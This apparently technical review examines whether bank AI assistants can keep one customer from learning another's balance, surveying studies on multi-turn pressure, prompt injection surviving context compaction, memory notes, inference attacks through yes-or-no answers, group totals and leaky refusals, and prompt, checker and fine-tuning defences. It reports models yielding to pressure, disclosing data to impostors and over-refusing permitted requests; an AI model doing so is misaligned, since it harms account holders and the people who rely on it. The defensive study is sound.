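The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model never stated the right answer. Where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question. A model can therefore give in to pressure while still keeping track of the correct position. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement.

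Financial assistants show a similar rise over fewer turns. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, sent 989 prompts about fraud, market abuse and other misconduct to nine models of up to 72 billion parameters. When a model did not give harmful help, an attacking model used feedback from three judging models to revise the request, for up to five rounds in all. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, the most resistant model at first, gave harmful help on 53.3% of prompts in a single turn and on 95.9% by the fifth round. Qwen3 30B went from 59.4% to 80.1%. The starting rates are high partly because the system prompt cast the assistant as a former rogue trader who explains financial crimes without moral judgement. The study also measured harmful guidance, not the disclosure of customers' data.

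Neither 2026 study proves that models weaken as a conversation goes on. Both count the conversations that have failed by a given turn, and that count can never fall. If each of five independent tries had a 53.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97.8% of the time, slightly more than Nemotron's 95.9%. In *SPINE*, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 of 100 false facts in the first five turns, 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five, and 8 of the remaining 55 in the five after that. The lower rate in the last five turns may be because the easiest cases had already failed.

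There is better evidence that the content of the pressure matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 50% of conversations when the challenges were written in response to its answers, and in 20% when they followed a fixed script. Dana may therefore get further by replying to the assistant's stated reason for refusing than by repeating the question. None of these studies tested a rule about whose account a user may see, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

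### When a summary replaces the conversation

When a conversation nears the limit of how much text a model can read, many assistants use context compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier turns and the software continues from the summary. Restricted data can remain in the summary because the instructions for writing it commonly require exact names and numbers. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) planted an attacker's account number in 20 live sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the number survived compaction in 19 of them. A summary of Dana's conversation could preserve Lee's $13,000 in the same way.

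Compaction can also corrupt the record of what the user authorised. Fei and colleagues studied Progent, software that reads the user's request, lists the tool calls the request justifies and blocks all others. In their banking example, a customer asks how much they spent in March. While checking, the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering a question about spending doesn't require a payment. The conversation then reaches its length limit and is compacted, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the customer's latest request and permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

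Progent makes this mistake because the software inserts the summary as a user message, which is where a tool such as Progent looks for the customer's words. The software did this in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

How a summary describes a past refusal affects what happens next. Summaries written with the instructions from Gemini CLI, another coding agent, described the attacker's payment as one that Progent had blocked. Progent's new list named the attacker's account in 3 of the 20 cases where the summary had kept it. Summaries written with OpenHands's instructions listed the payment as pending, and the new list named the account in 9 of the 11 cases where the summary had kept it. Similarly, a summary of Dana's conversation that read "still to do: provide Lee's balance" would turn the refused request into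 a task.

An attack can work through plain information, without a planted command. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, stated a different account number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked to pay the rent. Progent's list allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when GPT-4o wrote the list from the summary, and in none when it used the user's own messages. With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the failure rate from the summary fell to 59%.

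Fei and colleagues proved that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the chance that the system permits a payment to the account in a genuine record, and *p*_A the chance for a forged one. For any system that sees only text, without reliable information about who wrote it,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If a forger copies the genuine format perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts forged records as often as genuine ones. Dana's claim to be Lee's representative raises the same problem, because a true claim and a false one can use the same words.

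In Fei and colleagues' remedy, the agent continues from the summary, but Progent receives the user's original messages. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message on arrival, copies the messages unchanged across every compaction, and then checks that the list is complete and in order. If the check fails, Progent permits nothing. In 40 attacked test episodes, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. The check took less than half a millisecond per request. Fei and colleagues have not yet built it into a working product.

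OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026. The component that reviews the agent's actions now treats summaries as the assistant's text. When Fei and colleagues added a false payment request to a stored summary, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments and the later version approved none.

These remedies protect an honest user from a misleading record. But at Dana's bank, the user is asking for too much. An accurate copy of her messages shows only that she asked for Lee's balance, so the bank still needs the access rule to decide whether she may have it.

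### When a restriction drops out

A summary can also drop a detail that limited the agent. Fei and colleagues examined 410 banking cases in which the summary had dropped the attacker's account number. In 78 of them, Progent's new list still allowed the attacker's transfer because it permitted a payment without restricting the recipient. When they let the agent act under such lists in banking and office tasks, it carried out the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs, finding the missing detail by rereading the planted text.

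A summary can also lose a cancellation. Suppose Lee tells the assistant to let Dana see the account, then withdraws that permission an hour later in the same long chat. If the summary keeps the permission but omits the withdrawal, the assistant will still act on the permission. Fei and colleagues tested this by leaving out a later user message before the check. A version of their remedy without the completeness check accepted the shortened list in all 76 conversations, while the full version rejected it every time.

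Compaction can also remove the assistant's refusals. If the software resends the system prompt afterward, the model still has the bank's general rule but may have no record of already turning Dana down. Keeping every refusal in the conversation isn't a dependable solution either, because in 2024 experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, an earlier attempt in the context made the next one more likely to succeed.

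### Memory that outlasts the session

Some assistants save short notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A note may record a claim without its source. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same statement came once directly from the user and once from a source that could not authorise acting on it, such as a third party's report. Both conversations might produce the note "The user lives in Seattle", although only the first would justify changing the address on file.

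Zhan and colleagues tested seven methods of writing notes with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes implied more authority than the source had. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims became notes that overstated the source's authority, and most of the others never became notes at all.

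Leaving the source out of notes affected what agents did later. When Zhan and colleagues gave seven models notes without a source, the models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9%. It fell to zero when the software stored each note with a label showing what its source could authorise. With the labels, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before (40.0%, compared with 39.7%).

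A bank would have to adapt those labels. The experiment treats a user's direct statement as authoritative, which makes sense for a user's own address or preferences. Under that policy, if Dana said "Lee lets me see his account", her statement would get the highest label. A bank would have to store it as Dana's unverified claim and look up the permission each time.

### What the software should remember

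The software should keep the facts that decide access in records that no message, summary or note can change. The user's identity is the clearest example. The software gets it from the login and can give it to the model again at every turn, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the conversation.

A verification record needs to include who passed the check, which account it covered and when the verification expires, rather than just the status "verified". Dana's successful login would then count only for Dana's account, and claiming to have passed another check would have no effect. Meyer and colleagues built a simulated billing line that also keeps verification in the software.

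Past denials are harder to record, because a model that declines on its own may never send the software a request to log. The operator can fix this by having the assistant submit every request for account data to the software, which then issues the denial and records who asked, for which account and for what kind of data. The software can then match Dana's fifth attempt to the first four, even if all five were worded differently.

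The software should still apply the current rule to each new request rather than repeat its last decision, because Lee may have registered Dana as a representative since then, or the earlier denial may have been wrong. The bank can also keep a count of denials and, after several attempts on Lee's account, slow Dana's requests or alert staff.

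## How can a figure be learned from questions that never ask for it?

Dana can learn that Lee has $13,000 without the assistant stating the figure. An indirect query is a question that doesn't ask for restricted data but whose answer depends on it, and a few such answers can reveal the balance. Researchers studied this problem in databases long before language models existed. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which regulate the data a user may read, from inference controls, which stop a user from deducing confidential data by combining the answers to carefully chosen questions. An assistant can leak a balance through yes-or-no answers, values it computes from the record, totals for groups that include Lee, and even its refusals.

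### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose the assistant won't state Lee's balance but will say whether it exceeds a given amount. Dana knows only that the balance is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $100,000, which leaves 100,001 possibilities. She asks whether it is more than $50,000, and the assistant says no. From two more questions, she learns that it is more than $12,500 but not more than $25,000. From a fourth, she learns that it isn't more than $18,750, which leaves 6,250 possibilities.

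Each answer halves the range, so *k* answers can distinguish up to 2^*k* values. Sixteen answers can distinguish 65,536 values, which is too few, but 17 can distinguish 131,072. Dana therefore needs at most 17 answers to find the exact balance, or 24 to find it to the cent. A rough figure takes far fewer answers, as seven leave at most 782 possibilities.

Otroshi Shahreza tested whether models answer yes-or-no questions about another person's record when the system prompt forbids disclosing any part of it. He asked whether the person had a particular diagnosis, whether they were born before the logged-in user, and whether their social security number ended in a particular digit. The true answers were random, so a guess would be right about half the time. The table gives percentages for six of the twelve models, with written reasoning off. The last three columns show how often each model's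 yes-or-no answers were correct.

| Model | Questions answered | Diagnosis | Born before the user | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100 | 93 | 71 | 60 |
| Apertus 70B | 99 | 93 | 64 | 52 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 100 | 92 | 56 | 58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99 | 81 | 64 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 55 | 81 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 45 | 96 | 47 |

Gemma 4 31B had resisted direct and correction requests, but it was the most accurate model on birth dates. It answered "no" to almost every diagnosis question. Those answers reveal almost nothing, but they are false whenever the person has the diagnosis. The models usually answered when asked for the last digit, so their low scores there probably reflect the difficulty of the task rather than refusals.

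A question about whether a balance exceeds an amount is most like the one about birth dates, since both compare two quantities. If each answer were correct 96% of the time and errors were independent, all 17 answers would be correct in about half of Dana's searches. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise that to about 92%, but would take 51 questions. Repetition would help less if the model made the same mistake each time, which it may do.

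### Values computed from the record

A computed value can reveal much more than a yes-or-no answer. If Dana has $2,100 and the assistant says Lee has $10,900 more, Dana can add the two and learn that Lee has $13,000. If the assistant says Lee's balance would cover 13 full months of rent at $1,000 a month, but not 14, Lee has at least $13,000 but less than $14,000.

Otroshi Shahreza tested three computed values: the age difference between the user and another person, whether that person had any mental-health diagnosis, and how many other people in the records were older than the user. Because a model can answer such questions correctly by luck, he asked each one about two versions of the records that differed in one field, chosen so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignores the records can get both right only by chance.

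The table shows how often models got both versions right, and how often they disclosed the underlying birth date or diagnosis when the user asked for it directly. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Both versions right, reasoning off | Both versions right, reasoning on | Direct leak, reasoning off | Direct leak, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26 | 91 | 83 | 77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19 | 75 | 64 | 44 |
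| Qwen3 32B | 25 | 69 | 13 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12 | 57 | 80 | 68 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 14 | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With reasoning on, most of these models looked up the birth date or diagnosis and calculated the answer. Reasoning made Qwen3 32B's computed answers far more accurate, but an operator that tested it only with direct requests would conclude that reasoning had almost eliminated its leaks. Gemma 4 31B's answer rate instead fell from 34% to 4%.

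### Differences between group totals

Some assistants also report statistics about groups of customers. Suppose Dana's household has five accounts with an average balance of $8,400, and the four accounts other than Lee's average $7,250. The five hold 5 × $8,400 = $42,000 and the four hold 4 × $7,250 = $29,000. Lee's account therefore holds the difference, $13,000, though neither average reveals this by itself.

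*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows why refusing statistics about very small groups fails as a safeguard. The databases it studies give counts and totals for any group a user describes, with two limits. A database covering *n* people refuses to answer about groups with fewer than *k* members or more than *n* − *k*. Without the upper limit, a user could find one person's figure by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone.

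Their example is a hypothetical university's College of Mathematical Sciences, which has 12 employees, with *k* set to 2. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the database refuses to give the total salary for female computer science professors. But it reports total salaries of $90,000 for all five women and $75,000 for the four who are not computer science professors. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The group of four is a tracker, a group that the database will answer questions about and that lets a user calculate an answer the database refuses to give.

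This tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. It can be any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. If *C* is a group too small to ask about and *q* is the total for a group, then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

The first two terms together count the members of *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. The system may also refuse to give the total for everyone, but a user can get it by adding the totals for *T* and for everyone outside *T*. In the example, *T* can be the seven men. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women (including Dodd) earn $90,000, and everyone earns $194,000. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third again gives $15,000 for Dodd.

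Raising the minimum group size, *k*, doesn't solve the problem. Denning and colleagues proved that a database of *n* records has a general tracker whenever *k* is at most *n*/4 and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. No general tracker exists when *k* is above *n*/4, but a pair of groups can serve the same purpose until *k* reaches *n*/3. Trackers for particular people usually exist even when *k* is close to *n*/2, where the database refuses almost every question.

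If Dana's bank required every average to cover at least five accounts, it would block the average for the four accounts without Lee's. But it might still give the averages for all 40 accounts in their building and for the 39 other than Lee's. Even if the assistant rounded both averages to the nearest dollar, Dana could use them to work out Lee's balance to within $40.

A safer design divides customers into fixed groups and gives statistics only for whole groups. Denning and colleagues note that a user can then isolate at most a group, not an individual's record. However, the bank can no longer answer questions about arbitrary groups, such as Dana's household.

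### Can a model recognise a harmful combination?

Blocking these combinations would be easier if the assistant could recognise them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, tested this with models that translate questions into database queries. In one of their examples, a rule protects the names of students with learning disabilities. A user asks for the names of all students, then for the names of those without a disability. Neither list breaks the rule, but comparing them reveals the protected names.

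Liu and colleagues built a test of 540 conversations, averaging about two questions each and covering nine unsafe kinds and one safe kind. The model had to decide whether answering the latest question would reveal protected data, given the earlier questions. They also trained two small models on 28,883 synthetic examples with step-by-step reasoning about safety and about the query. For comparison, they tested software that searched the queries or their results for protected fields. The table gives the percentage of conversations judged correctly.

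| Method | Inference from group statistics | Comparing two lists | Safe conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 80.0 | 96.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Search of the queries | 80.0 | 88.0 | 60.1 |
| Search of the results | 3.3 | 36.0 | 87.5 |

Searching the results for the protected value missed almost every attack that used group statistics, because a sum or an average doesn't contain that value. Searching the queries caught most of these attacks but refused about 40% of safe conversations. Both searches used correct reference queries, an advantage they wouldn't have in a working assistant.

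Training helped the small model considerably, but it still missed a fifth of the attacks based on group statistics and refused about 16% of safe conversations. Its accuracy was only 63.9% when the user mixed unrelated questions into an attack. Its queries returned the correct result in only 33.9% of safe conversations, up from 26.9% before training.

These results may overstate how well the training generalises, because the same process generated the training examples and the test. On SecureSQL, an earlier test made by a different process, training raised the model's overall accuracy only from 54.9% to 64.4%. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

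### Refusals that depend on the balance

An assistant can also leak data through its choice of when to refuse. Suppose Dana asks whether Lee's balance is above a certain amount, and the assistant truthfully says "no" when it is below that amount but refuses to answer when it is above. A refusal then means yes, and Dana can complete the same 17-step search.

Otroshi Shahreza found this pattern when he asked models whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. It answered "no" for most of the remaining people without a diagnosis. In its reasoning, the model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so the decision depended on what it found. With reasoning off, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 12% and 10%.

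Qwen3 32B was therefore three times as likely to refuse when the person had a psychiatric diagnosis. If 10% of the people in the records had one, a refusal would raise the probability that a particular person had one from 10% to 25%. Gemma 4 31B refused for everyone in both groups, so its refusals revealed nothing about who had a diagnosis.

Software that decides which database queries to answer can have the same fault. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies auditors, programs that review each new query in light of the earlier ones and deny it if the answer would compromise someone's privacy. An auditor that looks at the true answer before deciding can leak information by denying the query.

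Suppose an auditor has already told Dana that the largest balance among Lee, Ana and Ben is $13,000, and that all three balances differ. Dana then asks for the larger of Ana's and Ben's balances. If the true answer is $13,000, Dana still can't tell which of them has it, so the auditor answers. If the true answer is lower, answering would reveal that Lee has the $13,000, so the auditor denies the query. But Dana can work out the reason for the denial, and so learns Lee's balance anyway.

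A simulatable auditor avoids this by deciding from the new query and the earlier queries and answers, without looking at the hidden data. Dana already knows everything the auditor uses, so Dana could predict the decision and learns nothing from it. In the example, the auditor must deny the query in both cases, because one possible answer would expose Lee. It therefore also withholds answers that would have been harmless. A later paper, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposes a method that avoids leaks through denials when users mix sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

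### Making every reply independent of the balance

The principle behind simulatable auditing can apply to everything the assistant sends, including its answers. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) call the general property noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Let *w* be a sequence of actions by all users, and let out(*w*) be what Dana sees afterwards. Let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with all of Lee's actions removed. Lee does not interfere with Dana if, for every possible *w*,

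out(*w*) = out(*P*(*w*)).

Suppose that only Lee moves money into or out of Lee's account. If the equation holds, Dana sees the same replies whether Lee has deposited $13,000, $50,000 or nothing, so no wording of a question can help her find the balance. The original definition assumes that a system's inputs fix its output. For a model that chooses its words at random, the probability of each reply would have to stay the same whatever Lee had deposited.

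The operator can test for noninterference by changing only Lee's balance and checking whether Dana's replies change. Otroshi Shahreza's paired records work the same way. Noninterference doesn't require the replies to be true, so an assistant that always says "no" would pass. The operator should therefore also require a plain refusal.

Noninterference is too strict if the bank wants Dana to see the household average, because Lee's deposits change it. The bank then has to make an exception, and noninterference can't measure how much that exception reveals. Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach doesn't address what users can infer from information they are allowed to see, and trackers rely on this kind of inference.

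### What other defences cost

Searching replies for the protected figure takes little compute and catches an assistant that states it outright. But a filter looking for $13,000 would let through "yes", "13 months", an average of $8,400 and a refusal. If the filter blocks only replies that contain Lee's balance, Dana can also suggest a figure and learn from a block that it was right. The filter may also block legitimate replies, for example if Dana's own rent deposit is $13,000.

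Query limits work only if they are very low. Five yes-or-no answers narrow Lee's balance to at most 3,126 possibilities, and two averages are enough in the household example. The limit must also cover all of Dana's sessions, which ordinary access controls don't track. *Secure Databases* (1979) concluded that such controls can't solve this problem because they keep no history of the information already given out. Even a limit that covers all sessions wouldn't stop two customers from sharing their answers. A strict limit would also inconvenience customers who have many legitimate questions, unless the software could reliably tell questions about their own accounts from questions about other people's.

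Random noise can protect statistics about large groups. Differential privacy is a standard way of adding it so that one person's data has only a limited effect on the probability of any answer. A setting called *ε* controls that effect, and smaller values mean more noise. With a common form of noise, the average error in the mean of *n* balances between $0 and $100,000 is

$100,000 / (*nε*).

If *ε* is 1, the average error is $1 for a group of 100,000 accounts, but $20,000 for Dana's household of five. The bank could publish a useful average for a city but not for a household. It also has to limit repeated questions or reuse the same noisy answer, because averaging 100 answers, each with fresh noise, would cut the typical error to about a tenth.

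Liu and colleagues compared their trained models with differential privacy, which they credited with nearly perfect security. But it scored zero for correct results on safe questions, because they counted only exact matches as correct. That measure is harsh for averages, where an approximate answer can still be useful, but appropriate when a customer asks for their own balance.

The most complete defence is to compute nothing from a record that the user isn't allowed to see. If the software never gives the model Lee's balance, the model can't compare it with a threshold, calculate from it or let it influence a refusal. In Otroshi Shahreza's control tests, where the context contained no personal records, none of the seven models disclosed protected data in response to direct requests or requests for corrections. To block the other ways of learning Lee's balance, the bank would also have to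 keep it out of any total or average that the software calculates for Dana.

The reply should also be the same if Lee has no account at the bank, because a different error message would reveal who is a customer. This makes the assistant less helpful to someone who has mistyped a name. The bank also loses some harmless uses of the data, such as telling housemates whether their combined savings would cover a deposit on a flat. It could still offer that service if every account holder agreed to share the total, but each would need to understand that the others may be able to work out their balance from the total.

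## Can instructions, checking models or training make the model enforce the rule reliably?

If the model can still access Lee's balance, the bank depends on the model to apply the access rule. The bank can state the rule in the prompt, have a second model check the first, or fine-tune the model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. All three methods reduce errors in experiments, but they often reduce false permits while increasing false denials, so an operator needs to count both.

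### One experiment with all three methods

Klisura and colleagues compared the methods on models that translate questions into database queries. They used two public collections of databases and questions, Spider and BIRD. BIRD has larger databases and longer lists of permissions. For each database they created four roles: one that could read everything, one that could read only certain tables, one that could read only certain columns of every table, and one that could read little beyond a few non-sensitive tables.

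A fixed program, called the policy engine, determined the right decision for each request. It permitted a request if the role could see every table and column the answer required, and denied it otherwise. This produced about 19,600 labelled requests for Spider and 35,800 for BIRD.

The scores describe the models' refusals. Precision, *P*, is the share of refusals that were correct, so low precision means that many refusals were false denials. Recall, *R*, is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, so 1 − *R* is the rate of false permits. Refusal F1 combines the two:

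F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A model that refuses every request has a recall of 1. If half of the requests are forbidden, its precision is .5 and its F1 is .667, so a useless assistant can score about two-thirds. The table compares the methods when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model and method | Spider *P* | Spider *R* | Spider F1 | BIRD *P* | BIRD *R* | BIRD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
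| GPT-4o-mini, rule in prompt | .912 | .708 | .797 | .649 | .762 | .701 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checking model | .893 | .862 | .877 | .775 | .947 | .852 |
| Mistral 7B, rule in prompt | .642 | .561 | .599 | .502 | .613 | .552 |
| Mistral 7B, with checking model | .909 | .842 | .874 | .769 | .869 | .816 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider | .936 | .929 | .933 | .562 | .807 | .663 |

### The rule in the prompt

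In the simplest version, the model received the question, the database's structure and the user's permissions, and had to write either a query or a refusal. GPT-4o-mini wrongly permitted 29% of forbidden requests on Spider and 24% on BIRD. About 35% of its refusals on BIRD were also wrong. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the query anyway. Models also confused similarly named columns, or allowed a forbidden column because the rest of its table was permitted.

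Longer policies made every method less reliable. Klisura and colleagues grouped BIRD's policies by length, with group averages ranging from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters. Between the shortest and longest groups, F1 fell from .81 to .63 for GPT-4o-mini with worked examples in its prompt, from .90 to .69 with a checking model, and from .77 to .55 for the fine-tuned Mistral. A bank that adds joint accounts, representatives and staff permissions to one prompt may therefore make the model less reliable at enforcing the simple rule that protects Lee.

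Models can fail to enforce even a short rule. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) invented a company with 45,233 employees and asked seven models for details about those employees. The rule allowed only an employee, their supervisor and human-resources staff to see that employee's data. Each prompt contained the rule, the requested record and five other records. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for five of the models.

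| Model | Permitted requests | Forbidden requests | Requests from a supervisor | False claims of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96 | 65 | 81 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 59 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 35 | 33 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 24 | 94 | 45 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 95 | 35 | 90 | 14 |

Llama 3.3 did very well on permitted requests only because it gave out data almost regardless of who asked. GPT-4o was too ready to refuse supervisors, whose requests the rule always allowed. GPT-4o mini's failures were mostly invented data or answers in the wrong format, rather than disclosures or refusals. All of these models are now old.

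How an operator supplies the rule also matters. Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, wrote artificial emails in which employees asked for confidential information. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini made the right decision in 90% of 300 cases when it received only the rule that applied, and in 85% when it received every rule in the collection. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 87% to 60%. Selecting ten likely rules by text similarity didn't solve the problem, because the search often matched prominent words, such as email addresses, instead of the situation. The best result with automatic selection was 77%.

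For comparison, 23 students judged 20 of the cases and agreed with the labels 79% of the time when shown the applicable rule. A language model produced the labels, so some disagreements may come from doubtful labels rather than the students' mistakes.

### Rules with exceptions

A bank's rule would need exceptions, such as one for registered representatives. Otroshi Shahreza used that exception to test false claims of identity, and he also tested whether models applied it correctly in other cases. A model had to check whether the record named a representative, whether the logged-in user was that person, and whether the permission covered the data requested. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model disclosed the data, with written reasoning turned on. Only the first column of figures should be high.

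| Model | Registered representative | User not registered | User claiming to be the representative | Health data outside the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 52 | 33 | 57 | 31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96 | 28 | 91 | 42 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100 | 6 | 72 | 59 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 94 | 62 | 87 | 74 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 81 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apertus 8B disclosed data to more impostors than to genuine representatives. Qwen3 8B usually checked whether the record named a representative, but not whether the login matched. Gemma 4 31B made no mistakes in any column, so an instruction can be enough for some models to apply a short rule with an exception.

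However, that success is narrow. Gemma 4 12B resisted impostors only with reasoning turned on. Reasoning made Qwen3 32B worse at limiting the scope of a permission, and its disclosures of health data rose from 2% to 59%. Better wording does not help consistently either, as we saw with the stricter rule against corrections.

### A second model that checks the first

Klisura and colleagues tested a two-step version in which one model wrote the query without seeing the permissions. A second model received the query, the user's identity and the permissions, then listed the tables and columns involved and decided whether the query could run. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut false permits from 29% to 14% on Spider and from 24% to 5% on BIRD. More than a fifth of the refusals on BIRD were still wrong.

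The result depended mostly on which model did the checking. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, all four query-writing models scored between .871 and .883 on Spider, up from .599 to .832 without a checker. When Mistral 7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries, recall was .950 but precision was .518. If half of the requests were forbidden, Mistral 7B refused about 88% of the permitted ones.

A checker can also make enforcement worse. DeepSeek-R1's false permits on Spider rose from 8% to 13% with the checker, though its refusals became more precise. With worked examples in the prompt, adding the checker lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 from .832 to .775 on Spider and from .780 to .720 on BIRD.

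Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, gave their checker more information: the company's policy, a checklist generated from it and the whole conversation. When the assistant tries to change something, such as a booking, the checker either allows the tool call or blocks it and reports the missing step to the assistant. They tested it with simulated customers from τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The right response was to refuse in 24 of the airline tasks and to act in 26.

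Kang and colleagues measured consistency with pass^*k*, the share of tasks that succeed in all *k* trials. If a task has a fixed chance *p* of success and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all *k* is *p*^*k*, so a 90% chance per trial becomes 66% over four. The measure suits a confidentiality rule because Dana needs the rule to fail only once. The table gives pass^4 as a percentage, with the same model acting as assistant and checker.

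| Model | All tasks, no checker | All tasks, checker | Refusal tasks, no checker | Refusal tasks, checker | Action tasks, no checker | Action tasks, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 58 | 75 | 100 | 19 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 78 | 96 | 100 | 50 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 60 | 75 | 100 | 23 | 23 |

The checker made refusals consistent without reducing the number of tasks in which the assistant acted correctly. A separate check also worked better than self-review. When GPT 5.4 had to reconsider its own actions using the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 rose only from 46% to 50%. But with a sample of just 24 tasks, a system that passes all of them could still fail on up to about 12% of similar tasks.

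In the telecoms part of τ²-bench, GPT 5.4 passed only 8 of 88 refusal tasks without the checker and 9 with it. False claims by customers also weakened the airline result. When the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, the system passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks with the checker and 18 without it. When the customer falsely claimed to have passed an identity check, it passed 23 with the checker and 17 without it.

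As built, this checker would do nothing about Dana's question, because it reviews only calls that change something and a balance look-up only reads data. Kang and colleagues note that operators could use more model calls to check other steps too, but didn't test that version.

Models also have difficulty judging whether a finished conversation complied with policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators' judgements of policy compliance with human judgements on τ²-bench conversations. Every evaluator agreed with the human labels less often than a baseline that labelled every conversation compliant. The human judges disagreed with each other in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, so part of the difficulty is that people interpret the policies differently, which leaves a checking model with no stable standard to apply.

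### Fine-tuning on permissions

Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider in the comparison by Klisura and colleagues. They trained Mistral 7B on questions paired with a role, its permissions and either the right query or a refusal. Its F1 on Spider was .933 for combinations of database and role it had not seen in training. On BIRD, the same model scored only .663, and 44% of its refusals blocked queries the role was allowed to make (precision .562). Llama 3.1 8B's F1 also fell, from .878 on Spider to .646 on BIRD, so the training taught the models to handle Spider's permissions much better than permissions in general.

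A model can also score well on familiar data without having learned to apply the rule. Hemken and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,564 of their artificial emails. The best version made the right decision in 98% of test cases when given the applicable rule, but also in 96% when given no rule. Without a rule, the students were right in only 56% of cases. The emails followed repetitive patterns, so the model had probably learned which kinds of email the dataset labelled as allowed. At a bank, the same email could be acceptable from Lee but not from Dana.

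Other researchers train the model to recognise the user's role. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) created two fictional organisations with 20 roles each. They trained some models to decide whether a role could ask a question, and others to write either the answer or a refusal. They used two datasets, one adapted from existing questions and one generated for the purpose.

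The most accurate classifier on the adapted data wrongly permitted 18.9% of forbidden requests and wrongly denied 4.7% of permitted ones. On the generated data, the most accurate classifier wrongly permitted 25.2% and wrongly denied 2.0%. Models that wrote the answer themselves did worse and wrongly permitted between 24% and 50% of forbidden requests across the two datasets.

The classifiers rejected outsiders far more reliably than insiders with the wrong permissions. On the adapted data, the best one refused 99.8% of requests from roles outside the organisation but only 81.1% from real roles that lacked access. Dana, a genuine customer asking about the wrong account, resembles the insiders. Claims of higher authority also led to errors. One model resisted misleading claims and commands in about 70% of cases, and in 87% after training on similar examples.

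In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out the permission check before answering. The operator's software puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt and attaches labels to documents and tools. The model states which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has and whether they match, then answers or refuses. The training examples covered users with the right permission, users with a different one and users with none.

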